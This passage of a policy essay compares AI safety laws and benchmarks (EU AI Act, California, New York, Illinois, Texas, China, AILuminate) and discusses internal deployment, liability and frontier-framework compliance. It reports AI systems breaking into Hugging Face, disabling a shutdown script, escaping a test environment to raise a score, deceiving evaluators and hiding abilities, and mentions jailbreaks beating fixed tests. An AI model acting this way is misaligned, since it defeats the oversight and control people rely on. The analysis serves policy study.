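Critics can reply that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, and that trustworthy AI advisers could warn them if their influence was shrinking. Norway is still a healthy democracy after decades of large oil revenues, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and its government still needs people to staff its offices and armed forces. A company or country that insists on keeping people in charge may also fall behind competitors that don't, even if everyone would prefer to slow down together.

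Research on gradual disempowerment is still mostly argument by analogy, and nobody can reliably estimate its probability. But it exposes a basic limit of the legal definitions. The definition in California's SB 53 requires a single incident, and the one in the AI Act requires a risk specific to the most capable models. Gradual disempowerment could result from thousands of lawful decisions, most of which look sensible on their own. Adding the term to SB 53 would achieve little, because no developer could measure or prevent the problem alone.

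Other laws address parts of the risk that people will gradually lose influence to AI. EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect people, and the AI Act will require human oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027. These rules keep a person involved in each decision, but an official who approves 500 recommendations a day has little influence over them. Governments could also track the share of national income that goes to human work, or the share of public decisions that nobody reviews. Kulveit and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring, which would be useful even if their larger fears prove wrong.

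### What follows from being named

The consequences of naming a risk vary a great deal.

| Regime | Publish | Assess | Reduce | Outside audit | Power to stop a model | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Some summaries | Yes | Yes | Commission can evaluate; Code usually asks for outside evaluators | Yes | European Commission |
| California | Framework and model reports | By the developer's own method | As the framework promises | No | No | Attorney general |
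| New York, from 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California | No | No | Attorney general; state office for filings |
| Illinois, from 2027 and 2028 | As in California | As in California | As in California | Yearly from 2028 | No | Attorney general; state agency for filings |
| Order 14409 | No | Government tests, if the developer joins | No | Government access, if the developer joins | No | Nobody |
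| Standards | Varies | Yes | Yes | Only if the company seeks one | No | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts them |

The AI Act is the only regime here that directly requires companies to reduce the risks it defines and also gives a regulator the power to act if they don't. Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk, or ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

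The state laws require a developer to follow its own framework but set no minimum level of safety for that framework. Suppose a framework says the company will restrict a model that gives expert help with a nerve agent in at least 90% of tests. The company can release a model that does so in 80% of tests without breaking that promise. A California State Assembly analysis accurately described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach". New York and Illinois will also forbid large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, so a company could file it correctly for a very dangerous model.

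The maximum fines also differ: a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million under the European law, but at most $1 million per violation in California, or 0.005% of its revenue. In all three states, the penalties for failing to file reports or follow a framework apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must still report critical safety incidents, but these laws set no fine if it doesn't. ARI adds that enforcement in California will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, since nobody outside the company routinely checks compliance.

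A risk named in the law can therefore be subject to only weak duties. The second premise is too strong because existing duties can also reduce risks the law doesn't name. Most duties apply to a whole model rather than to one danger. When a developer protects its weights against theft, they become harder to get for both a terrorist group and a group planning a coup. Monitoring for cyberattacks may reveal other suspicious behaviour. But these measures would do little to stop plotters who run the company or control the government that buys its models.

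### Internal use

A developer's most capable model is often available only inside the company. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An internal model may have access to the company's code and computers, and its developer may use it to build the next model. If it sabotaged that work, the damage could begin long before any release.

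State laws address catastrophic risks from internal use most directly. Large developers must cover internal use in their frameworks and review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also send state officials a summary of any assessment of these risks, usually every three months.

The public may learn very little about models that developers use internally. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, lawmakers removed internal assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. A developer must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others, so it could use a model internally for two years without publishing anything specific about it. Officials may not learn much either. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing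 internal risks less thoroughly.

The institute suggests that technical staff press their employers to promise more in their frameworks, because those promises become binding. A useful report would state, for example, how much computing power goes to AI-directed research, which systems the model can access, and whether it behaves differently in tests. Staff can also report dangers themselves, but California's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who discovers a problem may have to rely on general whistleblower law. Connecticut has adopted similar protections, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, although it has no frontier framework law like California's.

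Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use at all is, in Pistillo's words, "an open question". The Act's text supports both answers:

- **For coverage:** The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the Union, and its definition of that phrase includes supplying a system for the company's "own use". Recital 97 adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
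- **Against coverage:** Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, and an AI company could try to describe much of its work that way.

Recital 97 helps regulators, but a recital can't override an article. The "own use" wording applies to systems rather than models, and a company working entirely in San Francisco might not be using its system in the Union. The case for coverage is much stronger if the developer later sells the model in Europe. The Institute for Law & AI reports that some authors think the developer must then comply from the start of development, with only enforcement having to wait until launch. A model that never leaves the company could escape the duties altogether.

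The gap matters most for AI that automates AI research. The Code lists this ability as a source of systemic risk, but a developer might use it most heavily in a model it never sells. California's definition omits the ability, though the proposed AB 1 would add it. The Institute for Law & AI has published a proposal for "comprehension audits", in which the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research explain it to an independent auditor. If they can't, work on that piece stops until they can. The audits would test whether people still understand what they are building, without requiring a legal definition of self-improvement.

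### Negligence law

The three state laws leave other legal duties intact. Someone injured by an AI system can still sue its developer for negligence, even if the injury is far below the threshold for catastrophic risk. The injured person has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm through that failure.

This standard is broader than any list of dangerous conduct. It could apply to a truck bomb as well as a nerve agent, and to a model trained with 10^24 operations as well as one trained with 10^27. Following industry custom is not always a defence, as the 1932 tugboat case showed. The frontier laws may help people who sue, because a developer whose published framework describes how a model might escape its controls will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape.

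Developers will still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the particular way an AI agent caused harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that accepting this defence would misplace responsibility. This seems right, at least when the general danger is well known. If a company gives an agent access to a chemical plant, an accident is foreseeable even if the exact sequence of errors is not. However, New York's law preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible, and misuse cases will usually involve another party.

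Liability works worst for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a disaster would cost $5 trillion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and that the developer could pay at most $50 billion. The expected yearly costs are

1/10,000 × $5 trillion = $500 million for society

1/10,000 × $50 billion = $5 million for the developer.

A safeguard that halves the risk for $20 million a year would save society $250 million but the company only $2.5 million, so a company that considers only its own liability won't buy it.

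The nuclear industry has the same problem. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1957 American law that caps liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can get. This speeds up compensation but does nothing to limit the damage. Nuclear operators are also liable when poor security lets someone else cause harm, and the paper proposes a similar rule for AI companies.

Several state legislators want to go further. In New Jersey, Andrew Macurdy's bill A5090 would let the attorney general seek penalties and damages whenever a developer's AI engages in criminal conduct. Bills in New York and Rhode Island, which the law professor Gabriel Weil helped design, would make the developer liable even if it had been careful, as long as no user or intermediary was at fault. Such "strict" liability doesn't require lawmakers to agree on how likely a disaster is. But it doesn't increase the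 amount a company can pay, so the calculation above still applies. Weil has therefore also proposed punitive damages in smaller cases, to reflect the risk of a disaster too large for anyone to compensate.

The European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. A separate directive makes producers strictly liable for defective products, explicitly including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It should help people injured by commercial AI systems, but probably not people harmed by a model used only inside the company that developed it, because that model was never put on the market. Neither negligence nor product liability offers much protection against gradual disempowerment, which has no single defendant and no injury that a court could easily measure.

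### Criminal law and export controls

Criminal law is a good answer to deliberate misuse. Building a biological weapon is a serious crime, whether or not an AI law covers the model used to help build it. Police can also make arrests for conspiracy before anybody gets hurt, although the threat of prison won't deter everyone.

Criminal law is much less useful when an AI acts on its own. A crime normally requires a guilty act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, as Just Security explains. After the Hugging Face breach, lawyers asked whether OpenAI had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. One part of the Act covers people who recklessly cause damage, and a prosecutor could argue that it is reckless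 to give a capable hacking model a task, disable its safeguards and leave it some internet access. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the prosecutor would still have to show that somebody *intentionally* accessed the computer without permission.

In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, the Institute for Law & AI recommends that prosecutors test the argument anyway and that Congress amend the Act to cover developers who recklessly cause unauthorized access through AI agents. That change would fill a gap without any definition of AI safety. It would not help much against a coup, which is already illegal, because plotters who succeed would control the prosecutors.

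Export controls can take effect faster than any of these laws. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force two Anthropic models off the market within days. But they are a poor substitute for a safety law because they restrict who receives a technology, not whether it is safe. A developer could comply fully with them while its American staff let a poorly controlled model run its research. The third premise is therefore mostly wrong about misuse and mostly right about internal loss of control and gradual disempowerment.

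### Disclosure as a first step

Defenders of the state laws don't claim that the laws cover everything. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that acting too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by requiring companies to produce evidence that later laws can use. The researchers call the law a "critical first step" and say California must still respond to AI that fully automates AI research.

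This defence is reasonable, and California did begin revising its law within a year of its taking effect. But the evidence for that revision came largely from a victim and from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure, since state officials thought the Hugging Face breach fell outside the reporting duty. Because a disclosure law only requires reports of dangers that its definitions cover, lawmakers who want evidence for the next law should use broader definitions for reporting than they would for a ban.

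### Speculative risks

A stronger objection is that legislators shouldn't regulate dangers that may never appear. Compliance has costs now, while its benefits are speculative, and a rule written for an imagined technology may not fit the real one. Companies might also spend their safety budgets on remote scenarios and neglect fraud or unreliable medical advice.

The objection is now much weaker for loss of control and autonomous hacking, because both have happened on a small scale. It is still quite persuasive for AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment, though even there it is a better argument against bans than against modest precautions. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health imposed strict guidelines on recombinant DNA research, although nobody was known to have been harmed by it. The agency began relaxing them within three years as the evidence became more reassuring. This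 was easy because they were guidelines for research it funded, and a statute would have been harder to loosen. A duty to measure and report is similarly easy to remove, but an AI-enabled coup might be hard to reverse.

### Resilience

Some researchers think gaps in the definitions matter less than society's ability to withstand harm from any source. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policy should prioritize resilience. They doubt that controls on models can prevent misuse, partly because a model often lacks the context needed to recognize it. A request for a persuasive email might come from a marketing department or from a criminal planning to send it to a thousand pensioners, whereas an email provider can see the thousand messages and block them.

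The same reasoning applies to some catastrophic risks. If companies that make synthetic DNA check every order for dangerous sequences, they can stop a terrorist whether the instructions came from a frontier model, a small model or a textbook. This protection doesn't depend on a compute threshold, and it would still work if a foreign developer released a dangerous model. A government with a limited budget might well save more lives this way than by perfecting the definition of a frontier model.

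But resilience also needs law. DNA companies in the United States have long screened orders mostly voluntarily, so someone seeking dangerous DNA needs to find only one company that doesn't screen. Defences also work best against attacks people have already imagined. Hospitals can prepare for an epidemic and power companies can patch their software, but it is much less clear what they should do about a highly capable model that its developer can no longer control. For that danger, the most useful place to act is still inside the company that trains the model. European law's coverage there is uncertain, and American law mainly requires documentation.

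## Whether compliance with content rules stands in for safety

A second claim about these definitions is that people mistake obedience to content rules for safety. For example, a developer might see its chatbot refuse every request for a bomb recipe and conclude that the model can safely run experiments inside the company. The claim has four premises:

1. Laws and tests present content rules as safety rules.
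2. Content rules concern what a model says or shows.
3. A model that passes can still have dangerous abilities or hidden aims.
4. Companies or officials treat a pass as evidence that the model is safe.

Some of the labels are misleading, and a pass shows very little about hidden aims. But there is little direct evidence that anybody relies on a pass to rule them out. The frontier AI laws carry a similar but better documented risk, because a developer can comply with them by following rules it wrote itself.

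### Chatbot rules in California and Texas

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in effect since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators may offer these chatbots only if they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must tell the user at least every three hours that it is not human and remind them to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

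From July 2027, operators must also tell the state each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. That number will be hard to interpret, since a rise could mean either more users in distress or better detection.

SB 243 makes little use of the "safety" label. Its official summary mentions making chatbot platforms "safer for users", but its provisions use the word "safety" only in the title of another code. The law's duties also add to those under other laws, so complying with SB 243 doesn't excuse an operator from its other legal duties.

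The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, also in effect since January 2026, has a much broader title. A legislative analysis presents the bill as protecting "public safety", but most of its bans depend on intent. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A developer therefore doesn't violate the act if its chatbot encourages suicide against its wishes, or if its hiring tool ranks women lower by accident, because unequal results alone don't prove intent. The attorney general can't seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, which excludes most internal use.

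The Texas act also rewards compliance with NIST's generative AI profile, which does not list loss of control, a major danger, among its risks. A company escapes liability if it substantially complies with the profile or another recognised framework and finds its own violation through an internal review, so compliance alone is not a complete defence.

### AILuminate's safety grades

AILuminate, from the non-profit MLCommons, is a much clearer case of a content test with a safety label. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the official test, which sends a chatbot 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards, including self-harm, hate, defamation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A group of language models then checks whether each reply breaks the rules for acceptable content.

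MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades systems from "Poor" to "Excellent", and most of the grades are relative to a reference system that combines the results of two small open models. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many bad replies as the reference system. "Excellent" requires bad replies to fewer than 0.1% of prompts, or fewer than 12 out of 12,000.

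A buyer who looks only at a model's overall MLCommons grade could miss a high failure rate on one hazard. Suppose the reference system gives bad replies to 1% of prompts, and another model gives 50 bad replies, all to prompts about weapons. That is about 0.42% of the total, less than half the reference rate, so the model earns "Very Good" overall. But it failed 5% of the weapons prompts. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, and the model would be "Poor" on weapons if the reference system failed 1% of those prompts too.

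The grades are also a poor measure of what a model can do. In the published results for 2024 models, the 405-billion-weight and 8-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 both got "Good", although the larger one is far more capable. Adding a filter to Mistral Large's output raised its grade from "Fair" to "Good" without changing the model.

A model that can't explain how to make a nerve agent would get the same score for compliance with content rules as one that can but always refuses. Both are about equally safe for an ordinary customer to use. But a thief who copied the second model's weights could train the refusals away, and the company's own staff might use a version without them.

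Some of the rules also concern form more than substance. Medical, legal and financial advice passes in its category if it includes a suitable disclaimer, and assessors are told not to check its accuracy. A chatbot could recommend a dangerous dose of a drug and still pass in that category if it told the user to consult a doctor.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that the hazard list applies to content and was "not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". Each test is a single question and a single reply, so it can't detect a harmful relationship that develops over weeks. The prompts imitate naive users and users who know a few simple tricks, but not expert attackers. The twelve hazards leave out social bias because measuring it requires comparing many replies.

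### China's pass marks

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The word appears in the title of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services in effect since November 2025. The Chinese drafters used "security" in their English title, while the translators at Georgetown University mostly chose "safety".

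The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "the socialist core values concept", such as incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. The others are discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

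A company builds banks of questions covering these risks, and assessors test the model on samples from them:

- **Generated content:** assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.
- **Questions to refuse:** the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more.
- **Questions to answer:** the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 or more. These questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics.

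These pass marks apply to all the risks together. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on terrorism and extremism. If a model gave a bad answer to all 50 and a good answer to everything else, its pass rate would be

1,950 / 2,000 = 97.5%.

The refusal test has the same weakness. Only 20 of its 500 questions need to cover each risk, so a model that answered all 20 on one risk and refused the rest would still have a refusal rate of 96%. Random sampling would change these figures slightly. An average is much better suited to minor faults, such as a careless remark about somebody's home region, than to instructions for a weapon, where one good answer may be enough to cause serious harm.

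The standard is formally a recommendation but has considerable influence. Before offering the public a chatbot that could shape public opinion, companies must file it with the authorities, and the standard supports that process. Its predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, called on companies to submit a safety assessment when they filed and gave officials a reference for "judging the safety levels" of services.

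The 2024 document also warned companies about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and told them to watch for AI that could help with malware and biological or chemical weapons. But it set no pass mark for deception or self-replication. The 2025 standard kept the content tests and dropped this warning from its main text. It does require companies to check models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, but an aim that a model develops in training may not involve such a trigger.

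China addresses loss of control in a separate document. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) says AI must always remain under human control and calls for agreed principles on catastrophic risk. It warns that models may take permissions and resources without authorization, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. It gives examples from industry reports, including a model that disabled a shutdown script and one that broke out of its test environment and into a real system to improve its score. Singhal notes that the 2025 edition had already warned that AI might compete with humanity for control.

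The framework is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), says regulators can use it as a yardstick for companies, and expects companies that follow it to gain users' trust. China therefore has numerical pass marks and a filing procedure for content, but only guidance for loss of control.

| Rule | Status | Chatbot that encourages self-harm | Expert help with a weapon | Model that hides its aims |
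|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | California law | Covered, for companion chatbots | Not covered | Not covered |
| Texas act | Texas law | Only if someone intended it | Only if someone intended to encourage violence or crime | Not covered |
| AILuminate | Voluntary benchmark | Tested in single replies | Tests whether the model helps, not whether it could | Not tested |
| Chinese standard of 2025 | Recommended standard, used in filing | Covered, as a danger to health | Probably covered, as illegal or harmful content | Only checks for backdoors |

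### What safety benchmarks measure

Even a benchmark with "safety" in its name may mostly measure something else. Ren and colleagues (2024) tested this on dozens of language models in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by that score and their ranking on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

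The correlation with model capability was about 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A developer could therefore raise both scores just by training a more capable model, and then present the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. But on MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful behaviour in text-based games, the correlation was about −0.5, so more capable models tended to do worse.

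These results are dated, because the models are from 2024 or earlier. They also don't apply directly to AILuminate, which gives very large and very small models the same grades. Its problem is instead that it can measure refusals accurately and still provide little evidence about dangerous abilities or hidden aims.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 expert reviewers to study whether 445 language model benchmarks measured what they were supposed to. They found recurring weaknesses in how developers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. Only about 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models, so a small difference between two safety scores may be due to chance.

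In a study for AILuminate, the company PRISM Eval wrote jailbreaks and adjusted them after each attempt. Their success rate could rise from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds, so testing with a fixed list of prompts can greatly overstate how well a model resists a persistent attacker. In an AILuminate pilot test with images, some open models seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the request, so a later version that understood it might comply.

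Wang and Barocas (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that no test of a general model in isolation can adequately reveal concrete harms, because those harms depend on how people use the model. They therefore recommend regulating uses and effects. Their argument is persuasive for ordinary products and supports narrow laws such as SB 243, but it is less helpful for a model that deceives its developer during training, before the model has any customers.

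### Does anyone treat a pass as proof of safety?

The best evidence comes from China, where officials have used content tests as a reference for judging how safe a service is. A company that passes can reasonably say that it has met the state's basic safety requirements. But the same officials have supported the framework on loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers had warned about. They don't appear to think that complying with content rules is enough to make AI safe.

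MLCommons encourages a broad reading of its grades. *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes "safety grades" that organisations can build into their decisions immediately. When the benchmark launched, the group's president, Peter Mattson, compared it with industry testing for cars and planes, and hoped it would give companies "better clarity about the safety of the systems they use" (insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024)). But MLCommons warns on its results page that a good grade does not mean a system is free of risk. Buyers could therefore misunderstand the grade, though these statements are not evidence that they do.

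Other evidence counts against the premise that compliance with content rules stands in for safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all leading developers publish results of capability tests, but few publish results of responsible AI tests. If companies were using content tests to reassure the public about other aspects of safety, they would presumably advertise the results more. Expert reviewers also tend to assess content and other aspects of safety separately. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives companies separate grades for current harms and existential safety, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

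There seems to be no well-documented case of a regulator or company skipping a test for dangerous abilities because a model had passed a content test. Such a case would be strong evidence that compliance with content rules stands in for safety. The substitution may still happen informally, for example when a hospital's purchasing department sees a "Very Good" rating for safety and asks nothing more. For now, the broader claim depends on a plausible but undocumented worry about how people behave.

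### What content rules achieve

Content can contribute to deaths. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), cases like this led to hearings, investigations, and rules such as SB 243 and an earlier New York law. A California Legislature analysis says that SB 243 addresses emotional manipulation, particularly how chatbots respond to suicidal users. It is a safety law in the broad sense, and it can be justified without showing a risk of mass casualties.

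Content rules can also reduce catastrophic risk. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, a would-be terrorist without much skill has to find another source. Researchers who study catastrophic risk want this refusal as much as a consumer regulator does. Refusal works best when the developer keeps the weights private and can block users who keep trying. MLCommons accepts in *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* that models which perform well in normal use can fail under attack, and it now has a draft jailbreak benchmark.

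A failed content test can also reveal a deeper problem. Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code, and its answers then included malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claims that AI should enslave humans. A question about dinner parties or politics might have revealed the problem. Passing a content test is much weaker evidence that no such problem exists, because a model with a hidden aim can give polite answers, especially if it recognises the test.

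Separate laws can cover separate risks. California enacted SB 53 and SB 243 within two weeks of each other, and neither replaces the other. This is a good answer to the objection in California but a weaker one in Texas, which has a general AI act and no frontier AI law. A voter there could easily assume that a "responsible artificial intelligence governance act" covers the most dangerous systems.

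Narrower labels would help and would take little effort. MLCommons could call its results "content safety grades", and a filing in China could list the risks the tests did not cover. President Trump's order on "woke AI" at least avoids this confusion, because it sets conditions on the answers of models that agencies buy without presenting them as a test of safety.

### Following rules the developer wrote

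The frontier AI laws cover greater dangers than content rules do, but readers may similarly take a developer's compliance with its own framework as proof that the risk is acceptable.

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI had committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

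OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It did assess these models under an older internal document, the Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the framework's highest rating for cyber risk. The company calls the framework the foundation of its approach and says the newer document explains how its practices match legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the framework includes no assessment of loss of control. If correct, that is a serious omission, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier.

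The accusation is credible, but it shows that an assessment is missing, not that the model is dangerous. It also shows that a company can be held to its own framework. An outside group noticed the omission because OpenAI had made a specific promise, and noticing it would have been much harder if OpenAI had promised only to "consider" loss of control. Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason to promise less. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told *Fortune*. OpenAI could remove the tiers from its framework if it published the change and a justification. It could also have published a low tier based on weak tests, which would have satisfied a reader who checked only for the tier.

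In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It examined the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

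Why the risk is low matters as much as whether it is low. Risk may stay low as models improve if good safeguards are the reason, but the next model could raise it if the reason is limited ability. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Checking only whether Anthropic had published a risk report would not have revealed any of these concerns.

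Singhal's *The Conscience Fallacy* explains why both kinds of compliance can reassure people too much. Developers train a model to judge requests, which gives it something like a conscience, and people infer that the whole system is safe. But a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argue. Singhal adds that when such a system fails, people blame the model and the company adds another safeguard, while the people who made the decisions escape scrutiny.

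Singhal accepts that frameworks already assess how people will use a model and what risk remains after safeguards, but objects that developers still judge the results themselves. Meta, for example, commits to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but decides for itself what is acceptable. The paper explicitly leaves open whether the frameworks reduce risk and doesn't show that many people commit the fallacy.

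One of Singhal's proposals, which would be easy to adopt, is that incident reports record who made the relevant decisions as well as what the model did. After the Hugging Face breach, such a report would have named whoever chose to run the models on a system without routine monitoring. Other companies would find that more useful than learning that a model had "gone rogue".

The Illinois audits that begin in 2028 could repeat the mistake or help correct it. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework might find missing risk tiers like OpenAI's, but not the weaknesses METR found in Anthropic's evidence. Legislators could require auditors to say whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion about risk, and whether it would still hold for a more capable model.
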